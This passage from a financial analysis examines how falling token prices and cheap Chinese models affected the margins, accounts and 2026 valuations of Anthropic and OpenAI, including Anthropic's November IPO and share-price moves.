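In this formula, m is the gross margin before the price fall and f is the size of the fall, both as fractions of the old price. The table shows the results for a 41% fall, including two cases in which the cost of serving also drops. OpenAI's two efficiency gains in July add up to a saving of roughly 30%.

| Gross margin before the fall | Serving cost unchanged | Serving cost down 30% | Serving cost down 41% |
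|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | impossible | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 77% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

In the worst case, a lab that had a 40% margin hasn't cut its costs at all, so it spends 60 cents to serve what it used to sell for a dollar and now sells for 59 cents. Selling more then adds to the loss. But part of the 41% price drop in Ramp's data probably came from customers choosing smaller models and reusing more cached text, both of which cost a lab less to serve.

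### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and added third-quarter accounts a week later. The 2026 figures in the table come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the 2025 figures come from a draft that Tencent News described. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before tax and any gains or losses on financing.

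| | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.59 billion | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$8.06 billion | −$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The loss has little to do with selling tokens. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules make the company record the increase as a loss, even though no cash leaves the business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, puts the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

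Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss had two main causes, according to the prospectus. The company spent $5.0 billion on computing power that it rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. It also recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

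#### What price cuts cost Anthropic

Lower prices reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to the prospectus quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The reduction came from cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. It would have risen by $6.0 billion if customers had used just as much at the old prices, so the lower prices reduced the quarter's growth by about a tenth.

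The $600 million probably understates the effect of competition. It doesn't appear to count customers who move from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, or from Claude to Kimi. It also predates the November price cut for Fable.

Profit is much more sensitive to price than revenue is. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charge, was 15% for the quarter, down from 19%. That is a profit of about $2.5 billion. If Anthropic cut all its prices by a further 10%, with the same usage and costs, that profit would fall by $1.7 billion, or two thirds.

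Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, the valuation specialist Damodaran (2026) attributes the slowdown to OpenAI gaining market share, Anthropic being short of computing power, and some companies moving to cheaper open-source models. Mowshowitz puts more weight on Anthropic's own products. He writes that users disliked several Opus releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it could not have served all the work that went elsewhere, so some of the switching may not have reduced its revenue.

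#### Gross margin

Anthropic's gross margin is harder to estimate than its revenue. Damodaran reports that computing costs, the company's largest expense, fell from more than 250% of revenue to 48% of quarterly revenue. If that figure includes training as well as serving, then serving alone took less than 48%, and the gross margin would be above 50% before other direct costs. The expensive short-term computing probably lowered the margin in the third quarter.

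While Anthropic was still private, the commentator Shanaka Anslem Perera estimated its gross margin at 40% and argued that its valuation depended on reaching 77% by 2028. The difference is large enough to determine whether Anthropic could survive another 41% price fall without reducing its serving costs. Both estimates are consistent with the analyst Benedict Evans's (2026) view that inference has a positive gross margin, which means Anthropic earns something on each token before it pays for research.

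#### Computing commitments

Anthropic's draft prospectus, which became public in September, listed $518 billion in commitments to computing and infrastructure. The total was $895.4 billion by 2 November and nearly $901 billion by 10 November, according to *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (Singh, 2026). About $121 billion of that is due to Google's cloud business. The chip supplier Broadcom is lending Anthropic up to $42 billion towards a five-year lease worth $125 billion.

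Rijo says the commitments run over the next two decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, $895 billion is about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The actual payments may well come sooner.

These contracts should lower Anthropic's costs by replacing the expensive short-term capacity. But the payments stay the same if token prices fall, so a price war would hurt Anthropic more than a company that rents by the month. Anthropic can still reduce its cost per token by getting more tokens out of each chip. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit to draw on at the end of September. Damodaran still sees some risk of default and gives the company's bond rating as BB+, one step below investment grade.

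#### Customers and contracts

Customers can cut their spending on Claude quickly. 정 reports that usage-based billing brings in 79% of revenue and subscriptions 21%. Many large customers have no long-term contract, according to the prospectus. Damodaran says the five largest customers provide a quarter of revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft bring in 44% through their cloud platforms, and all three also sell their own models.

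So far, customers have used this freedom to spend more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers spent at least $1 million each over the past year, and about 250 spent more than $10 million. A ninefold increase can't continue for long, and it came in a year when coding agents first became widely useful.

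More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, so the company can't build a good model, stop spending on research and collect the profits. A realistic estimate of its 2031 profit margin has to account for the cost of developing the next model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it successfully uses AI to speed up its research.

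### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI started the year ahead of Anthropic, with $5.7 billion of revenue in the first quarter, according to the newsletter A Letter a Day (2026). By the third quarter, its revenue had grown to about $10 billion, but it was well behind Anthropic. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, which would be about $13.6 billion, or $1.36 for every dollar of revenue. The 24-fold difference is only approximate because the two companies use different accounting methods. OpenAI also buys more of its chips and servers directly, while Anthropic rents most of its capacity.

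OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. EconoTimes also reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. OpenAI had just halved the price of its Sol tier, so lower prices may have cancelled out higher usage. If its effective price fell 20% over those two months, for example, it would have had to sell 25% more tokens to keep revenue flat.

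But OpenAI gets most of its revenue from consumers, whose monthly fees did not change, so weak subscription sales could also explain why revenue was flat in the autumn. Without separate figures for subscriptions and the API, it is impossible to tell how much the price cuts contributed. Either way, two months of flat revenue are hard to reconcile with a valuation that assumes years of rapid growth.

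### Working backwards from $1.5 trillion

Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A buyer at that price can ask how much the company would have to earn to justify it. The calculation needs five assumptions:

- The buyer wants a return of 10% a year.
- The buyer holds the shares for five years.
- Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no new shares.
- After five years, the company is worth 25 times its yearly profit.
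- Its profit margin is 25% after tax and all other costs, including research.

The company would then have to be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.1⁵, or about $2.4 trillion. At 25 times earnings, that requires a yearly profit of about $97 billion, which at a 25% margin requires revenue of about $390 billion. The next table varies only the margin and compares the revenue needed with Anthropic's current rate of about $68 billion a year (four times its third-quarter revenue).

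| Profit margin in year five | Revenue needed | Multiple of current rate | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $966 billion | 14.2 | 70% |
| 15% | $644 billion | 9.5 | 57% |
| 20% | $483 billion | 7.1 | 48% |
| 25% | $387 billion | 5.7 | 42% |
| 30% | $322 billion | 4.7 | 37% |

The revenue Anthropic would need also depends on the earnings multiple. If investors paid only 15 times earnings in 2031, as they might if Anthropic's growth had slowed, the company would need $644 billion of revenue even at a 25% margin. Issuing new shares would raise that figure further, because the profit would be divided among more owners.

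The calculation also assumes that Anthropic will put profit first. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

A small drop in prices can greatly reduce the valuation. Suppose Anthropic would reach $387 billion of revenue with a 25% margin at its planned prices, but prices turn out 10% lower, with the same usage and costs. Revenue would fall to $348 billion and profit from $97 billion to $58 billion. At the same multiple and 10% return, the company would be worth about $900 billion today instead of $1.5 trillion. The July argument is strongest here because prices don't have to fall to Chinese levels to seriously reduce the valuation.

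Usage would change as prices fell. If the effective price fell 20% a year for five years, Anthropic would need about 17 times as many tokens to raise its revenue 5.7-fold. If it fell 41% a year, Anthropic would need about 80 times as many, which means usage would have to grow 2.4-fold every year. OpenRouter's daily volume grew faster than that, roughly 25-fold in about a year, though many of those tokens were very cheap. Anthropic would also have to cut the cost of serving each token sharply, or the extra volume would bring in revenue without profit.

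The same method gives OpenAI a lower target, but OpenAI starts from a harder position because its losses now exceed its sales. At its March valuation of $852 billion, it would need about $55 billion of profit after five years. With a 25% margin, that means about $220 billion of revenue, 4.4 times its autumn rate.

### The case for low margins

*AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), a Vox article republished by ChinaTechNews, makes the fullest case that selling AI models will become a low-margin business. Investors expect the leading labs to be very profitable because the market could cover almost every kind of office work and because few competitors can afford to develop a leading model. Vox argues that the Chinese labs have undermined the second reason. If a rival can nearly match a leading model for much less money, the high cost of research no longer keeps competitors out, but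 the American labs still have to pay it.

Vox contrasts the labs with Facebook, which could add a user at almost no cost and keep its position because people wanted to be where their friends were. Claude's users gain much less from one another, and Anthropic has to keep building expensive new models to retain them. In a competitive market, a technology can be extremely useful while most of the benefit goes to customers through low prices.

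The Economist similarly argued that competition among hosts of open-weight models drives down margins. Z.ai and MiniMax already have thin gross margins and large losses, as one would expect from this argument. In August, Fortune (2026) reported the economist Torsten Slok's calculation that companies selling AI models and applications had an operating margin of minus 59%, compared with plus 41% for makers of chips and equipment. Slok concluded that investors, not customers, were funding the AI boom's profits.

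Other sceptics focus on price. New Constructs' *The Price Is Not Right For Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a July report from a stock-research firm, describes an enormous price gap between models of similar ability. ION Analytics' *Anthropic's record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) warns that open-source competitors and a price war could keep Anthropic from reaching a projected $200 billion in revenue.

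The evidence on prices supports only part of this case. Kimi K3, one of Vox's main examples, cost only 10% less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Vox also qualified the claims for K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max with "allegedly" and "purportedly". Slok's average doesn't show how widely margins vary, since Anthropic's operating margin was 8% in the second quarter and minus 3% in the third. If margins do fall, Chinese labs may not be the main cause. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are closer in ability to one another than to DeepSeek's, so competition among the three companies could erode their profits.

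### The case for strong demand

정 reports that Morningstar, an investment research firm, expects companies to pay more for the most advanced models as they adopt agents for complex work. The firm thinks Anthropic's growth will depend on how long it keeps its technical lead. On this view, customers save money on easy work and spend more than they saved on jobs that were previously impossible.

Anthropic's third quarter fits that view, since growth in usage outweighed the $600 million effect of lower prices about tenfold. The autumn fits it less well, because OpenAI's revenue was flat and Ramp's customers raised their spending on Anthropic's tokens by only 0.5% in October. One slow month is weak evidence, but a company that has to grow by 42% a year for five years needs to average about 3% a month.

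A second reply, from PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), is that customers want the most completed work per dollar, so a company can charge more for a model that needs fewer attempts. The high cost of running K3 on long office jobs supports this, but the argument is weaker against DeepSeek, whose prices were low enough to make up for frequent failures.

PitchBook also expects switching costs to protect Anthropic for longer than its technical lead will. Its earlier note, *Anthropic* (2026), estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months. But companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software, and PitchBook says that changing the model doesn't easily undo this. It put Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54%.

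This protects the programming tool more than the price of the model. A developer who likes Claude Code may still use it less or choose a cheaper Claude model. Cursor, one of the largest buyers of Claude, built its own replacement on a Kimi model. PitchBook itself warns that reliance on coding is a risk if that market stops growing or splits among specialised tools.

Both sides could be right about different customers. Damodaran's August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (NYU Stern, 2026), divide the market in two. In the mass market, products are standardised, prices fall and the company with the lowest costs wins. In the premium market, sellers of powerful, customised products can charge more, but each improvement also raises their costs. Closed models suit the premium market because they give their makers more power over prices. It is still unclear how large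 the premium market will be, which matters for Anthropic's valuation because Chinese models are already strongest in the mass market.

### Published valuations and their margins

In *Is Anthropic worth $2 trillion?*, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni (2026) values the company by multiplying its 2028 revenue, its profit margin, and the price investors pay for each dollar of profit. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes annualised revenue of $65 billion as a third of Anthropic's own projection for 2028, which implies a projection of roughly $195 billion. On that revenue, a $1.5 trillion valuation would be about 31 times 2028 profit at a 25% margin and 77 times at a 10% margin.

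More detailed valuations also depend heavily on the margin. The table gives Damodaran's own estimate, his August calculation of what a $2 trillion price would require, and two calculations by New Constructs. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) summarises the New Constructs calculations.

| Valuation | Revenue it assumes | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Damodaran's estimate: $1.48 trillion | almost $1 trillion in 2036 | 27.5% |
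| Damodaran, working back from $2 trillion | $1.2 trillion in ten years | 30% after tax |
| New Constructs, working back from $2 trillion | $3.6 trillion in 2035 | 10% after tax |
| New Constructs' lowest case: $144 billion | about $445 billion in 2035 | 20% after tax, reached over ten years |

To justify a $2 trillion price for Anthropic, New Constructs and Damodaran require almost the same profit, about $360 billion a year, or twice what Nvidia earned in the past 12 months. They disagree about whether Anthropic could charge well above its costs. Damodaran assumes it could, which gives it three times the profit margin that New Constructs allows, so it would need only a third of the revenue.

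Damodaran's estimate almost exactly matched the price investors paid three weeks later. The Chinese financial site JRJ reports that the estimate uses a 9.74% cost of capital, the rate for discounting future cash, and assumes $1 of investment for every $3 of extra revenue. His scenarios for revenue in 2036 range from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. If the operating margin were 10% instead of 27.5%, operating profit in 2036 would fall from about $275 billion to $100 billion. If the valuation fell in proportion, it would drop to around $540 billion.

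New Constructs' lowest case looks too pessimistic about margins. The firm's report, published on 6 October, put Anthropic's 2025 operating margin at minus 175%. If the forecast starts there and raises the margin gradually over ten years, as the description suggests, it includes years of heavy losses. But Anthropic was already close to breaking even in the second and third quarters of 2026. The firm's middle case, with revenue growing 36% a year from 2028, gives a valuation of $1.1 trillion.

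At the other extreme, SemiAnalysis wrote in July that Anthropic could become the first $6 trillion company, citing its pricing power and gross margins. At 25 times earnings and a 25% profit margin, that valuation would require $960 billion in annual revenue, about what Damodaran expects in 2036. SemiAnalysis published its analysis before the third-quarter slowdown and before Anthropic cut the price of Fable.

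In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, the finance author Ludovic Phalippou (2026) argues that the inputs to a valuation matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast them for a company whose main product is so new. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows how much one input, next year's revenue, can matter. It assumes that a buyer pays $2 trillion and that, after next year, Anthropic grows as fast as Google's parent Alphabet did in its best decade. The buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year if next year's revenue is $193 billion, but only 2.2% to 4.5% if it is $82 billion, which is less than the roughly 5% available from US government bonds.

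## What investors paid between July and December 2026

Both labs' valuations rose by about half between spring and autumn. Anthropic went from $965 billion in May to about $1.5 trillion at its IPO in November, and OpenAI went from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion. But both labs had hoped for higher valuations, so the July argument could still be partly right if cheap Chinese models explain the shortfall.

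| Date in 2026 | Company | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI | Private round of $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May | Anthropic | Private round of $65 billion | $965 billion |
| June | OpenAI | Target for an IPO | up to $1 trillion |
| September | OpenAI | Target for a private round | $1.4 trillion |
| October | OpenAI | Reduced target for the same round | $1.25 trillion |
| October | Anthropic | Investors' expectation for the IPO, previously $2 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |
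| 18 November | Anthropic | IPO price of $83 a share | about $1.5 trillion |
| 4 December | Anthropic | Share price of about $126 | about $2.3 trillion |

### OpenAI's filing and its delay

OpenAI's March valuation was $730 billion, excluding the $122 billion it raised. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion of that, but $35 billion of its investment depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

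OpenAI filed its IPO papers in June, aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion and a listing as early as September (The Business Times, *OpenAI files for US IPO with US$1 trillion valuation target*, 2026). Within three weeks, it was leaning towards waiting until 2027. Advisers had offered Sam Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at $1 trillion and listing sooner for less, according to a New York Times report summarised by Quartz (2026). He refused to go below $1 trillion.

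SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, and its shares soared in the first week. It then lost more than $600 billion in market value in three trading sessions, Global News reported, but was still worth more than at its IPO.

OpenAI's stated reason for waiting was volatile markets, but PitchBook (2026) thought four others mattered more:

- SpaceX's fall raised doubts about how long individual investors would support a giant listing.
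- OpenAI would have had to publish its 2025 losses alongside Anthropic's first profit.
- It had already revised its spending plans once.
- Nothing forced it to set a price yet.

The list doesn't include Chinese models. Kimi K3 cannot have caused the delay, because Moonshot unveiled it three weeks later, but the timing doesn't rule out some influence from the cheaper models that DeepSeek and Z.ai had released in April and June.

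### The July market fall

Moonshot unveiled its K3 model on Thursday 16 July. On Friday, the chipmaker TSMC fell 7%, although it had reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, a Japanese group that had agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's March funding round, fell 9%. Z.ai fell almost 30%. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) said that a sell-off of chip shares was already under way and that K3 seemed to make it worse.

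American shares fell much less that day. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 1.4% and Nvidia 2.2%, according to the brokerage Webull. *How your winning stock-index fund can turn on a dime* (van Doorn, 2026) found that Nvidia was the only one of 30 large chip stocks still up for the month, with a gain of 1.4%. The July article put Nvidia's loss after the launch at almost $600 billion, but this doesn't match a 2.2% fall, which would be that large only if Nvidia had been worth about $27 trillion. The article's figure may have come by mistake from January 2025, when Nvidia did lose almost $600 billion in a single day after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

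Other chip shares had fallen mostly before Friday. Cherian, Ahmed and Krauskopf's *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades* reports that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index dropped about 10% that week, including 1.6% on Friday. It had lost about 8.5% by Thursday's close. Some of Thursday's fall may have been an early reaction to K3, but the index had been falling since 22 June. Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026) quotes an analyst who called the decline a correction after prices "got to extremes".

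Nvidia's shares recovered quickly. By 5 August, they had risen for five days in a row to a two-month high, according to a headline listed with 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026). Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026) reported on 29 July that most of the other chipmakers were still up for the year and that the broader market was near its record high.

### OpenAI's lower target

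In September, OpenAI was in early talks about a private funding round that could value it at $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. It then asked for $1.4 trillion. By 22 October, it had lowered the target to $1.25 trillion because some investors objected to the price, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American firm Coatue were to lead the round, which was to raise up to $30 billion.

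US technology shares also fell, losing more than $1 trillion of value on 22 October, according to Young (2026), in *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback*. Meta had just said that it needed to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" for AI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had warned that a shortage of capital was slowing the construction of AI systems. These worries were about the cost of data centres. Falling token prices would make that cost harder to recover, but Young does not report that investors made the connection.

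Even the lower target was 47% above the March valuation. The March investors' shares would have gained that much, because the $1.25 trillion excludes the new money and the $852 billion includes theirs. But OpenAI struggled to find enough buyers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites a CNBC figure of $15 billion raised by 12 November. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that in December OpenAI gave investors more time to join the round, which was by then $20 billion.

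### Anthropic's IPO and first weeks of trading

Investors had expected Anthropic to list at about $2 trillion, but by October they were discussing $1.5 trillion. Young links the drop to slower revenue growth. The company first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which valued it at roughly $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Demand was strong enough for it to sell 980 million shares at $83.

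The banks then used their option to sell more shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, sold for $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price, EconoTimes reports. Several of them sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, so they had reasons to fund it besides the expected return on the shares.

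The table shows the share price from the IPO to 4 December, with two market values for each price. The closing prices for 19 November and 4 December are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

| Date | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, IPO price | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
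| 19 November, close | about $97 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Lowest price that week | $73.85 | $1.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.4 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| 4 December, close | about $126 | $1.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

On 1 December, Anthropic's shares traded above $110. On the morning of 4 December, they reached $124.17, then fell almost 8% within minutes, according to the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 (*Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*). They still closed at a record, up 4.1%, according to 商业侦探社 (2026), *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？*. The publisher labels that article as AI-generated, so the closing price is less certain than the other prices.

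#### Two market values at one share price

On 24 November, the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported that Anthropic's market value had fallen below $1 trillion when the shares touched $75.61. That price was only 9% below $83. The market value appears to have fallen further, by a third since the IPO, because the two valuations are based on different numbers of shares.

The $1.5 trillion at the IPO is a fully diluted valuation. It includes shares that don't exist yet but that employees and others have rights to receive, for example through options. At $83 a share, it implies about 18.1 billion shares. Stock-market websites usually count only existing shares. 东方财富网's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put the market value at $1.57 trillion when the price was $118.855, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. At $75.61, the existing shares were worth just under $1 trillion, while the fully diluted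 valuation was about $1.4 trillion.

The fully diluted figure is better to compare with $965 billion, because valuations in private rounds normally include options and similar rights too. Using the smaller figure would make it look as if Anthropic's value had barely risen by 24 November.

### What a price move can show

A share price reflects what investors already expect, so only news that surprises them should move it. Analysts measure the effect of a piece of news by subtracting the part of the move that the wider market explains:

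unexplained move = share's move − b × market's move

Here *b* is how strongly the share usually follows the market. If *b* is 1 and a share falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2%, the unexplained move is −3 percentage points. Analysts can attribute that move to the news only if nothing else important to the company happened that day.

#### Applying this to July

K3 surprised many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They had not expected a Chinese lab to come so close for another six months. But Nvidia's unexplained move on 17 July was only about −0.8 points if *b* is 1. Nvidia's shares often move more than the market, and a higher *b* would leave even less of the fall unexplained.

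Other news affected markets the same day. According to another summary by Webull, renewed violence between the United States and Iran made investors more cautious, and Alphabet's shares fell on reports that Google would delay its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. OPB's *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026) adds that shares in several companies fell after they reported earnings. South Korea's main share index had moved by more than 6% on three days that week, before K3 could have had much effect.

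Chip shares are also a poor guide to the labs' prospects, because a cheap open-weight model could take revenue from Anthropic while increasing demand for Nvidia's chips. SoftBank's shares are a better guide because the company has a stake in OpenAI. They fell 9%, much more than the American market, which is the best sign from July that K3 hurt the labs' prospects. But SoftBank has other technology holdings, and TSMC, which has no comparable stake in OpenAI, fell almost as far.

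#### Applying this to November

By November, investors could directly measure the effect of cheap Chinese models on Anthropic. But K3's prices had been public for four months, so buyers at $83 could already take them into account. A fall in the following days therefore had to come from something new, and there was a lot of other news.

Nvidia lost 47.5% and the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% between 6 October and 20 November, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Nvidia fell 14% on 20 November alone, Anthropic's second day of trading. SoftBank fell 14.5% that day, much more than after the K3 launch.

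Nvidia was also in a leadership crisis, with Huang losing his job in mid-November and returning on the 23rd. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic一度暴跌14%，创始人套现逾5.6亿美元* (2026) explains that his return could also matter to Anthropic because he promotes open-weight models. Nvidia makes its own and supports American startups such as Reflection AI that develop them, so this open-weight competition does not come from China.

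The same article reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had each sold more than $280 million of shares. They sold to the IPO's banks at $83 a share, so their sales did not add to the selling on the exchange on 24 November.

Index funds probably helped the rebound. They have to buy a company's shares when it joins the index they track, regardless of its prospects. MSCI, which compiles indexes used by funds around the world, added Anthropic after the close on 30 November, the day its shares rose 15.9%. The research firm Intropic estimated that by the end of the year such funds could buy the equivalent of 30% of the shares sold in the IPO, or more than 250 million shares. The IPO shares were only about 9% of all existing shares, so purchases this large could move the price a lot. Anthropic will also join the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December.

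Index buying doesn't explain every gain. On 27 November, Anthropic rose 11.0% and the Nasdaq Composite 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). If Anthropic moves one-for-one with the index (*b* = 1), 8.7 percentage points of its gain are unexplained. But *b* could easily be 2 or more, and a few days of trading aren't enough to estimate it.

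The trading on 4 December is more relevant to the July argument. News had just come out that OpenAI's revenue was well below its internal projections, and Nvidia had delayed its quarterly accounts. 商业侦探社 reports that Nvidia fell more than 7% that day while Anthropic rose. If investors had thought OpenAI's shortfall meant cheap models were eroding revenue at every American lab, Anthropic should have fallen too. They more likely thought the problem was specific to OpenAI or good for Anthropic, although buying ahead of the Nasdaq 100 change makes this uncertain.

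### What analysts blamed

Reports on these price moves often named Chinese models in July and rarely did so later.

| Price move | Reasons reported | Chinese models named? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's delay, June | SpaceX's fall, comparison with Anthropic, revised spending plans | No |
| Fall in chip shares, July | Earlier excessive gains, borrowed money, AI spending, Iran, K3 | Yes, among several causes |
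| OpenAI's lower target, October | Investors' objections, falling technology shares | No |
| Lower hopes for Anthropic, October | Slower revenue growth | No |
| Anthropic's fall, November | Nvidia, US elections, Apple, a high IPO price, open-weight models | In one account |

Even in July, most reporters treated K3 as adding to an existing problem. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* says the release "added further fuel" to a sell-off. At the end of the month, Axios named two Chinese threats, K3 and the IPO of ChangXin, a memory-chip maker. The IPO has nothing to do with the price of AI models. Axios also pointed to Alphabet, whose AI spending had pushed its quarterly investment above the cash its business produced.

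Before Anthropic's listing, investors' worries were mostly political and financial. The Associated Press's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) cited volatile markets, a possible regulatory crackdown by a Democratic Congress, public hostility to AI and the events at Nvidia. After the shares fell, Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026) reported Bloomberg's explanations, including Apple's plan for its own AI agent. Fiona Cincotta of the brokerage StoneX told 华尔街见闻 that slower data-centre construction could hold back Anthropic's new models. The fund manager Peter Andersen thought the IPO price had been too high.

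Only 정 treated Chinese price competition as a central cause of the November fall, while also blaming OpenAI, Google and the cloud companies that sell Claude alongside their own models. Analysts' explanations are weak evidence because analysts often pick the day's most prominent news after seeing the price. The count mainly shows that few people in the market were talking about Chinese models by the time Anthropic listed.

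### Comparison with the July warning

Investors who ignored the July warning did well. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation included roughly $100 billion of new cash. Without that cash, the company was valued at about $1.4 trillion, 45% more than in May. At the 4 December price, Anthropic's May investors had more than doubled their money on paper. OpenAI's March investors were up 47% on paper, though they could not sell at that price on an exchange.

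But a higher valuation doesn't show that cheap rivals did no harm, because both companies' revenue had also grown. Dividing the valuation by annual revenue removes much of that effect. Anthropic's ratio was about 20 in May and 22 at the IPO, so investors paid slightly more for each dollar of revenue after a summer of price cuts. OpenAI's ratio fell from about 37 in March, based on first-quarter revenue, to 25 at the October target. Its investors had become less optimistic, which is consistent with the July argument. However, slower growth or competition from Anthropic and Google would also lower the ratio, and Anthropic's ratio didn't fall even though it faced the same Chinese prices.

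The $500 billion gap between the hoped-for $2 trillion valuation and the actual $1.5 trillion is a poor measure of what competition cost. The reported reason for the gap was slower growth, and Damodaran listed switching to cheaper open-source models as one of three causes of that. But investors had never bought at a $2 trillion valuation, and by early December the fully diluted valuation had passed that figure, although Chinese models were no less of a threat than in October.

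Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have been worth in November without cheap Chinese models, but a rough estimate can start from the $600 million that lower prices took from its third-quarter revenue. At 22 times revenue, that $2.4 billion a year would have added about $53 billion, or 3.5%, to the IPO valuation. The effect of price cuts could be several times larger, because the extra revenue would have been nearly all profit and investors would also have expected higher prices in later years. Only part of the effect would be due to Chinese models, though, since OpenAI and Google were also pushing Anthropic's prices down.
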